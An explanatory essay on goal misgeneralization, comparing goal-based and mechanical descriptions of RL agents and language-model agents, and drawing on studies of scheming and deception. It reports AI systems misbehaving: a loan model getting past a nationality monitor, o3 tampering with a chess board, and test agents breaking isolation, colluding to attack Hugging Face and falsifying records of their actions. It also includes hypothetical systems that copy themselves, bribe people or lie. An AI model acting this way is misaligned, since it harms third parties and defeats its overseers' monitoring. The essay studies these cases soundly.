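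In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and there are no other rewards. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

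One of their maze experiments had a similar result. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. The maze network that others later learned to steer sometimes did the same. In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. It was then tested in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to get there. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designer intended, since the training reward fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well.

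In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them and the detour delayed its reward.

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its capabilities in the new situation but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimising something other than the reward it was trained on. They contrast this with capability failures, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

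### Two definitions, and a case on which they may disagree

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure in a way that applies to any learning system. A network's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the network does the corresponding task well there without further training. The network is capable of a task if a little further training would let it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a network is capable of what the intended goal requires but behaves consistently with a different goal. The definition explicitly does not require the network to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it.

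One of their examples shows why they separate this failure from others. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot and did far worse than a random policy, even though it received its penalties as an input and could in principle have noticed that something was wrong. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is much less harmful than navigating skilfully to the wrong spheres.

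Langosco and colleagues also give a stricter, formal definition, which requires that an agent description predict the behaviour better than a device description does, in the sense of Orseau and colleagues. They checked this definition on artificial paths in a grid. A path that led directly to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent's. A path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route had a probability of about 0.07.

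They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. If the short rule "run right and jump over things" predicts the CoinRun agent as well as any goal does, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization does not meet their formal definition. It would still meet Shah and colleagues' definition, because an agent that follows the rule reaches the end of the level.

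### Three descriptions of the CoinRun agent

Before the test, an engineer could have described the agent in at least three ways that fit the training levels: it wants the coin, it wants to reach the right-hand end, or it is a device that runs right and jumps over obstacles. The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose could not have distinguished between the two goals on those levels, because the agent reached the coin whenever it reached the end.

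The descriptions differ in what they predict when someone changes the levels.

| Change to the level | It wants the coin | It wants the right-hand end | It runs right and jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in the middle | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| The agent can pass through the end wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Keeps running right |
| A barrier blocks the way, and the only route past it starts on the left | Takes the route | Takes the route | Gets stuck at the barrier |

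The agent's behavior when the coin is moved is strong evidence against the idea that it wants the coin. The evidence is imperfect, because even an agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit visible coins slightly more often, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that had a memory, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

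Moving the coin cannot distinguish an agent that wants to reach the end of the level from a device that runs to the right, since both run to the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level". If the wall marks the end, the result is evidence against that description.

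The critic's estimate of future reward, however, was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. An engineer who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, even though both networks were trained on the same rewards.

One could still describe the agent as wanting to get as far right as possible, wherever the wall is, and the barrier would help test that description. Suppose the engineer puts the coin back at the end, blocks the way with a barrier too high to jump, and builds a staircase of crates over it that starts some way back to the left, in full view. To get further right, the agent must first go left to the staircase. A device that simply runs right will push against the barrier until time runs out.

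If the agent gets stuck, however, it may simply never have learned to turn back, which would be a failure of capability. The engineer can reduce this doubt by training the agent on several kinds of leftward detour and testing it on a new kind. Each new kind of detour the agent handles adds an exception to the device description ("run right, except at a staircase, except at a pit…"), while the goal description, "it gets to the far right by whatever route there is", stays the same length. Eventually the goal description becomes the better one by Dennett's standard, regardless of how the network works inside.

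### Which goal will training produce?

These tests reveal a policy's goal after training. Engineers would rather know it beforehand, but in 2022 nobody could predict it. Shah and colleagues admitted that the idea of goal misgeneralization does not let anyone predict whether training will produce the intended goal or a different one. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitutes that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that occur more often. Keys became such a substitute when there were few keys and many chests.

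More varied training often solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over the last fifth of it. The problem was harder to fix in the maze, where the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, tested a different remedy, in which the agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there.

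*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a substitute goal can survive training that includes some counterexamples. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes, and a mouse scores 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and the best possible average is 1. Training never finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this one. In general, if the share of training levels where the two goals require different behavior is no larger than the shortfall in average score that training allows, some policy that training could stop at pursues the substitute goal perfectly after deployment.

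This theorem proves that the wrong policy is possible, but not that training will produce it. In CoinRun, including 2% of counterexamples in training can be enough to prevent it.

Their remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. A policy's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score there and its own. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the 99 ordinary mazes and 1 in the maze where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that selects high-regret levels will therefore keep placing the cheese outside the corner as long as the mouse ignores it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible against a perfect adversary of this kind is also within ε of the best on any mixture of the same levels, if the agent can observe which level it is in. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary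 training but still failed in some cases.

To use this method, the designer must be able to generate the levels that expose the substitute goal, and her reward must be correct in those levels, but she doesn't have to guess the goal in advance. Neither condition is easy to guarantee outside a simulator.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict the outcome from an agent's training history. They trained 12 agents to find one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 copies of these agents to find a second kind. They tested each of the 108 agents 100 times on each pair of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

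Nothing in the training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to make sense together, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Under this model, if an agent prefers a cross to a ring 73% of the time, and a ring to a diamond 73% of the time, the cross scores 1 higher than the ring and the ring scores 1 higher than the diamond. The cross therefore scores 2 higher than the diamond, so the agent should prefer the cross to the diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

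Agents clearly kept some of their preference for features of the first object after they had trained on the second. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more and the new shape less than it otherwise would have, so reversing the order of the two stages could change its final preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model that represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how reward would change them at each stage. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for types of training that they had not used to fit it.

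*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplified the maze used by Langosco and colleagues, because the objects in it may have differed in more than colour and shape. It noted that even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Shape usually influenced the agents in this study more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had chosen by colour. So an engineer cannot yet take a rule such as "networks choose by shape" from one set of mazes and rely on it in another.

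Still, Brown and Young's result is the best evidence here that attributing preferences to a model-free policy can predict what it does in new situations. The prediction depended heavily on knowing the training history of the agent and of many others like it. The new situations were new pairs of objects in familiar mazes. A network that adds up points for colour and shape, then heads for the object with the higher total, would show the same coherence without planning.

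### Does past success support predictions about the unprecedented?

A common argument about advanced AI is that the wrong goal might lead a system to cause human extinction by doing something unlike anything it has done before. If having a goal just means behaving in ways that Dennett's intentional stance reliably predicts, this argument has a gap. The stance has succeeded only in situations that did not involve extinction, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to succeed in one that does. On this view, Dennett may well be right about what people mean by "agent", but the case for danger has to rest on something else, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of policy its training favours, or trends across many systems.

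A defender of the intentional stance can reply that we can require our account of a system's beliefs and desires to hold in new situations, as well as explain past behaviour. Building such an account requires assumptions about the system's architecture and training, but these support the stance rather than replace it. We still use the stance to specify what we are trying to predict, which is behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal.

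CoinRun supports the objection. Three descriptions predicted the agent's behavior equally well on the training levels, and more correct predictions on those levels could not have shown which description would still work when the coin was moved. Knowing that the coin had always been in the same place during training would have helped.

But any description of past behaviour can fail in a new situation, whether or not it mentions goals. "It runs right and jumps", for example, might fail on a screen turned upside down. Any prediction about a new case needs a reason to think that whatever produced the old behaviour will work the same way there. For the Sokoban network, one such reason is that it applies the same weights to every square of every board. For Brown and Young's agents, the reason is that a pattern held across a hundred similar agents.

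Both sides therefore agree that facts about mechanism and training have to support the prediction. They still disagree about whether attributing a goal to the agent adds anything once those facts are known. An engineer gains nothing by attributing a goal to a Q-table, because she can look up the next action. Attributing one to the Sokoban network helps her a good deal, because she can then predict, without tracing thousands of activations, that the network will probably get the boxes onto the targets of a new level. What researchers know about those activations gives her grounds for trusting the prediction.

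In *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022) describe a system that explains unfamiliar events by combining the rationales of familiar ones. Suppose it has seen a stranger approach a customer at a petrol station to ask for directions, and another customer run from a burning car. If it then sees a customer run from an approaching stranger, it can infer that she felt threatened, even though it has never come across a carjacking. Stacy and colleagues accept that an agent may be "oblivious" to the reasons for its behaviour if it learned the behaviour instead of planning it. They also want the explanation to yield further predictions, so that an observer can check it. However, the system explains the customer's behaviour after she has started running, whereas a safety engineer needs to predict behaviour before it happens. If she predicts a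 catastrophe, she can't check the prediction by waiting.

### How a policy acquires a harmful strategy

The most important question for safety is whether a policy can find harmful means that nobody trained it to use. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for delivering boxes, and a guard sometimes switches it off. If the guard is present during training, runs in which the robot happens to avoid the guard's corridor end in more deliveries, so training makes that choice more likely. The finished policy then avoids the guard even if it has no representation of switches or deliveries.

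Suppose the guard arrives after training, when the policy is frozen. A reactive policy will avoid him only if it generalises from something similar, such as a habit of steering around people. A planner that knows what the switch does can work out that meeting the guard means no more deliveries, and can take the other corridor the first time. To find the harmful strategies a reactive policy might use, an analyst should therefore look at the behaviour its training rewarded and at similar behaviour. For a planner, the analyst also has to consider everything it could work out from what it knows.

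Reactive policies can still hoard resources. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step runs, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step runs, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step runs encountered situations without monsters during training and did not make this mistake. Like the surplus keys, the shields had been useful in training, and the agent did not need to discover that they were useful.

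Shah and colleagues also imagine a much more capable system that writes software and has learned to pursue clicks on the button that accepts its work, instead of the quality of the work. After reading widely on the internet, it understands that people are monitoring it. It secretly copies itself to other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. They say the story is quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Each step depends on the system working out what would lead to more clicks. A policy that had only formed a habit of producing work that people accept could not arrive at the theft unless its training had rewarded something like it.

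Another of their stories is harder to classify. A scheduling assistant has learned to book restaurants for a user called Alice. When a pandemic begins, it keeps suggesting restaurants although she has asked for a video call. Habit alone would explain that, but the assistant also tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. A planner might invent this lie to get the booking, but a reactive policy might also produce it if reassuring Alice had often led to bookings in training.

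Planning gives designers another place to intervene against goal misgeneralization, though it does not protect a system from it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and evaluate them with a separate estimator, which can reject a bad target before the agent acts on it. A reactive policy has no stage at which to catch such a mistake. The Sokoban network showed that an engineer cannot tell from the training method alone whether a policy plans or is reactive.

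### When talk of goals helps and when it misleads

An engineer who expects a policy to be unreliable in new situations will prepare for it to stall or wander. An engineer who thinks in terms of goals will also prepare for it to go efficiently to the wrong place, which did more damage in the experiment with the misleading bot. She will ask what else was always present when the policy was rewarded, then build situations where that thing and the reward are separated. The CoinRun test came from that question, and the adversary of Abdel Sadek and colleagues automates the search for such situations. An engineer can do all this without assuming that the policy has a goal in any deep sense.

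An analyst who predicts behavior from a goal may credit the policy with more coherence than it has. The agent in Keys and Chests sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held. We would not expect this from an agent that wants keys, but a network that responds to the look of a key might well do it. The agent that collected too many shields still ate some apples, so it was not simply pursuing shields either.

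A similar mistake can occur in arguments about catastrophic risk. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems which competently pursue a wrong goal may seek power and deceive their operators to achieve it. That may be true of capable planners, but the experiments by Langosco and colleagues are not evidence for it. They say they have not shown that their agents learned any internal optimisation process.

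Overestimating a policy's coherence can also make it seem safer than it is. If the warehouse robot had the goal of delivering its boxes, it would stop at a hole in the floor, because falling in would prevent the delivery. But a reactive policy that has never encountered a hole may drive straight in.

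## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model starts as a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it tools such as a web browser or a command line and train it further by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. For this further training they commonly use policy-gradient methods, which are model-free. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward often comes only at the end of the task.

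The question of whether model-free agents have goals therefore applies to the agents that companies now sell as assistants and programmers. But these agents have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, and many write out their reasoning before they act, so some of the arguments about maze-running and tabular agents don't hold for them.

### Which arguments carry over

The main argument against saying that a Q-table agent has goals was that the table does not record where actions lead. A language model has learned to predict text about spoiled food, locked doors and stock-market crashes, so it can often predict where an action would lead without having tried it. If someone tells it that the cheese on the right has gone bad, it can go left the first time.

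Each token of the written reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, becomes part of the network's next input. A network with frozen parameters can therefore use this text as memory, much as the Sokoban network used its activations. It can list its options, write down what each would lead to, compare them, and choose. If the choice depends on that comparison, the agent is not reactive, even though a fixed function produces every token.

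A devaluation test shows planning only if the change is new to the learner, and nobody can be sure of that for a network trained on much of the internet. An agent that refuses spoiled cheese may have worked out the consequences, or it may be repeating what people usually write about spoiled cheese.

Turner's warning against inferring an agent's desires from its reward also applies to language-model agents, and it extends to their written reasoning. If an agent writes four sentences of reasoning and then a correct answer, and earns a reward of 1, the basic policy-gradient update makes every token in those sentences more likely, even in sentences that had no influence on the answer. Training can therefore preserve reasoning that reads like a plan but does not guide the action.

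Training can also produce reflexive behaviour that looks like deliberate scheming. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a language model trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another made the decision from the summary. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor.

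The agent might have worked out how to hide what it was doing, or training might have left it with a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question. The warehouse robot that learned to avoid the guard's corridor raised the same problem.

### Having an ability and using it

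Because a language-model agent receives its goal in words, a researcher can ask how fully it pursues that goal. Its success rate alone does not answer the question, since an agent can fail at something it is trying hard to do. The researchers behind *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* therefore measured what each model could do on small tasks, then checked how much of that ability it used in a larger one. Their score is

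goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its measured abilities in full. A score of 1 means full use, even if the model is bad at the task.

In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. To calculate R*, the researchers gave the model the single task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest.

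Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm, so choosing at random gives 16 on average. If the simulation gives 17.8 and the model's own towers average 17.2, its score is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.67.

In a second task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to plan two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build them, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the last task, it had to measure the blocks, then plan and build the towers under the same conditions.

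The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that required gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

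A model's success at a task did not determine its goal-directedness score. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the others on the larger task, even though they could build a requested tower almost perfectly in isolation.

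The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. This is some evidence that the score measures a lasting trait, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

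The score depends on the assumption that a small task reveals a model's full ability. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what that training rewarded. The researchers compare this to an animal that pursues food while saving energy. A low score can therefore mean that the model pursues the goal in the prompt weakly, or that it is also pursuing something else.

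The study's results describe models from early 2025, which companies have since replaced. It also left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. However, anyone can apply the method to a newer agent whose task can be divided into parts.

### A key without a door

A model can also fail because it represents its situation incorrectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this by examining both an agent's behaviour and what researchers could decode from its activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published. It was given a whole maze as text, with one token per square, and chose one step at a time after reasoning in writing.

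The researchers made 300 mazes of different sizes, with layouts ranging from open floors to dense walls. The agent chose a best available step 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the agent following a simple rule such as "head for the top right corner", which the mouse trained by Langosco and colleagues seemed to follow.

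They then put a locked door between the agent and the goal. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, although it reached the goal in nearly all of them. 75% of its suboptimal steps led towards the key.

This test resembles the one with the robot and the propped-open door. In about five runs out of six, the agent walked past a key it did not need, as it should if the key is only a means to the goal. In the other runs, the key seems to have attracted it for some other reason, though it may sometimes have moved onto the key's square by accident. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress the association.

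Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. Preferring that route was not a planning failure, since it was no longer than the other, but it confirms that keys attracted the agent. The agent succeeded slightly less often with the key (71.4%) than in the same maze without it (75.5%).

These results are weaker evidence of planning than the same results would be for the robot. An engineer could make sure that a robot had never seen an open door, but GPT-OSS-20B was probably trained on many descriptions of games with keys and doors, so it might have learned separately that a key without a door is useless.

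### The map and the plan

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse searching for missing cheese. An observer has to know where the mouse thinks the cheese is to understand its behavior. The researchers tried to find out the equivalent for GPT-OSS-20B.

Probes were trained on the language-model agent's activations from just before it began to reason. Given the coordinates of a square, each probe had to identify what was there: the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor, or nothing because the square lay outside the maze. A probe consisting of a small neural network got about 70% of squares right. On mazes of 11 by 11 squares it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but missed many walls.

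Most of the agent's steps made sense on the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. In an open maze, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a wrong step often fits a slightly distorted map by chance. The real maze also predicted the agent's steps better overall than the decoded maps did (about 87% against 82.5%). The researchers attribute this to picking only one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the decoded maps did better than the real maze, but allowing more candidates also makes a match easier.

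The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten steps. Their decoder had to predict all ten at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to work out later ones. Before the agent began reasoning, the decoder predicted the first step correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the first five steps correctly 7.3% of the time. Guessing each step at random would get the first five correct 0.1% of the time. But routes tend to continue in one direction, so always guessing five moves to the right would probably beat 0.1% too.

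After the reasoning, the decoder got the first step right 66.5% of the time, but it did worse than before on sequences of five or more steps. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from about 75% to 60%. As the agent reasons, its activations seem to represent the next step more clearly and the wider maze less clearly.

When researchers edited the routes they had decoded from the Sokoban network, the agent changed course, which showed that the network used those routes. A similar test on GPT-OSS-20B gave weaker evidence. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the maze tokens or at the token just before the action. GPT-OSS-20B contains information about the maze and its own upcoming steps, but nobody has shown that it acts on the particular maps and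 plans the probes found.

### Why language models are hard to interpret

An observer who knows roughly what an animal wants can infer its beliefs from its behavior. Smith and colleagues point out that observers often know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes.

A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under normal questioning, and they found it hard to make it stop. The effect was weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself, while the second had led it to play a role.

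In another case, a test of honesty cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asked whether they were safe. The model assured him that they were, although its instructions implied a breach. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers told models in such tests to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always broke character. It is unclear whether a model playing such a role is trying to deceive anyone.

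Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may be easier to study than models that only converse, because observers can compare what the agents say with what they do. We can catch human liars in the same way. If someone says a safe is empty and then goes to fetch money from it, we believe the action over the statement. When a model that only converses makes two contradictory statements, an observer has no obvious way to choose between them.

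Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise how researchers describe "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace was optimistic about a chimpanzee called Nim until he studied recordings of the lessons and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

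One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is a paper claiming that language models often know when someone is evaluating them. Models that were shown transcripts and asked whether they came from evaluations did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network's ability to sort indoor from outdoor photographs does not mean it knows whether its own computer is indoors.

In another study, a model working for a fictional car company followed a request to post positive comments about the company's research. Later, when asked to report any unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The study called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical. Summerfield and colleagues also object that many experiments give a model conflicting instructions and then treat its choice as a sign of hidden aims. A model told to recommend one dessert,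 and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising. The performance does not show what the actor wants or how he will behave outside the theatre. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept some of the evidence. For example, they agree that OpenAI's o3 cheated often when it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games against a strong chess program.

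### The interpretationist reply

These cautions do not show that language models lack beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good enough sense of what it does. Dennett's theory is one version of this view, and *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) applies interpretationism to ChatGPT. Smith and colleagues take a similar view.

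Many everyday attributions succeed by this standard. For example, a programmer may notice that Gemini "thinks" she is using one tool to manage her software when she is using another. She can fix the problem by adding a line to the prompt, without knowing anything about the network's activations.

An interpretationist can also accept that it is sometimes unclear exactly what a model believes, because the same is true of people. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the flat, but he clearly believes it is at home.

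The comparison with an actor also has a limit. An actor playing a gangster robs nobody, because everything around him is part of the play, but a model playing a ruthless trader makes real trades if it is connected to a real account. To predict those trades, an observer needs to know what the trader character wants, whatever may be true of the model in other roles.

But this reply narrows the attribution, because "it wants profit" now describes the model only under one set of instructions. If that description predicts the model's behaviour there, that is no reason to expect the same behaviour under other instructions. Someone who claims that the model itself wants profit needs evidence from many different prompts, including some that give it no reason to play a trader. Interpretationism specifies what would make the claim true, but researchers still need experiments to find out whether it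 is.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Smith and colleagues think an agent's written reasoning, which often includes an explicit aim, is useful but incomplete evidence of its goals. When a current model writes that it intends to deceive someone, we can usually classify what it does next with little doubt. Current models also struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, so a long scheme will probably show up in the text.

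An omission from a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. Some researchers read this as concealment, but Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often an honest model would mention a hint, because nobody has established how written reasoning relates to the computation behind it.

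Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. Smith and colleagues add that future models may do more of their thinking within the network, or write in a code that a monitor cannot read.

An agent can also state an aim and then not act on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks again but did not do so. Investigators should therefore check whether an agent's behaviour fits its stated aim, preferably in situations where a different aim would lead to different behaviour.

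### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then let METR, which evaluates AI systems, independently examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

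The rival explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Each agent's task was to obtain a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. According to the test's designers, perhaps 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Many of the agents were given one of these programs and were confident that the task was impossible, so they did not expect to find a legitimate solution.

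Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had also found another way to work out the flags. They did not think this was enough, because they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They still lacked a way to make a flag look properly earned, and they hoped that records of other runs, held at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer judged this.

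Their other activities fit this explanation. Before the attack, most of the message board activity was about ways to fool the scorer. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined were clearly interested in altering the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about this always concerned the automatic scorer, not people. An agent that only wanted an answer would have had less reason to falsify its record.

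The belief behind these actions was false, because OpenAI had not switched on any check of how the agents obtained their flags. They could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. To explain why they went further, an observer has to know both the reward or score and what the agents believed about the scorer. The intentional stance is most useful in cases like this.

Which of the two motives the agents had affects what a developer should do. If they were seeking the answers, making the answers inaccessible would remove the reason for the attack. If they were trying to understand the scorer, they might attack any place that seemed likely to hold information about it, even one without answers. In that case, removing the impossible tasks or truthfully telling the agents how the scoring worked might do more to prevent an attack, although explaining the scoring would also have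 made cheating easier.

Individual agents' motives may have differed from the group's. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others' research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which seems to count against the idea that each agent simply wanted a passing score. But the agents who recruited them looked for ones that were running out of time, and told at least one that it had already lost its chance of passing. An agent that expected to fail anyway could join without lowering its expected score.

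METR had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. The reasoning seems to have been fairly candid. Agents that tried hard to disguise their actions did not appear to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suspects that this is because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, or because the agents had learned in training to ignore the possibility of scorers reading it.

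There are still reasons for caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents built from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked entries, although all the ones METR found were small tests.

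The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some of them may have joined out of a habit of doing what other agents asked. Telling the agents the truth about the scorer would do little to change such a habit, and the next request might have nothing to do with a test. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies address the cause.

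## Using intent to govern learned policies

METR wanted to know why the agents attacked Hugging Face because different motives called for different remedies. Courts and regulators have further reasons to ask why someone acted. Intent affects how severely they treat a harm, and some acts are wrong only because of the intent behind them. Laws that define a wrong by its intent are harder to apply to a learned policy.

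### What intent does in law

Criminal courts usually punish intended harm most severely, followed by harm that the person knew would happen, and then recklessness and negligence. Ashton and Franklin describe two ways to avoid grading a machine's intentions. Engineers can focus on preventing the harm regardless of intent, and lawyers can rely on negligence, which depends on how a reasonable actor would have behaved rather than on the machine's state of mind.

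Some wrongs, such as deception, depend partly on intent. Ashton and Franklin cite work by Kneer on the everyday idea of deception, which requires someone to present a falsehood as fact, know that it is false and intend the other person to believe it. Suppose an agent that sells tickets tells customers that only two seats are left, when there are fifty. It made a mistake if it took the number from an out-of-date database, but it deceived them if it made up the number to hurry them into buying. A model-free agent, however, might produce the sentence merely because customers who read it during training bought more tickets. It would mislead people just as reliably as an agent that meant to deceive them, but without any information about how many seats are left.

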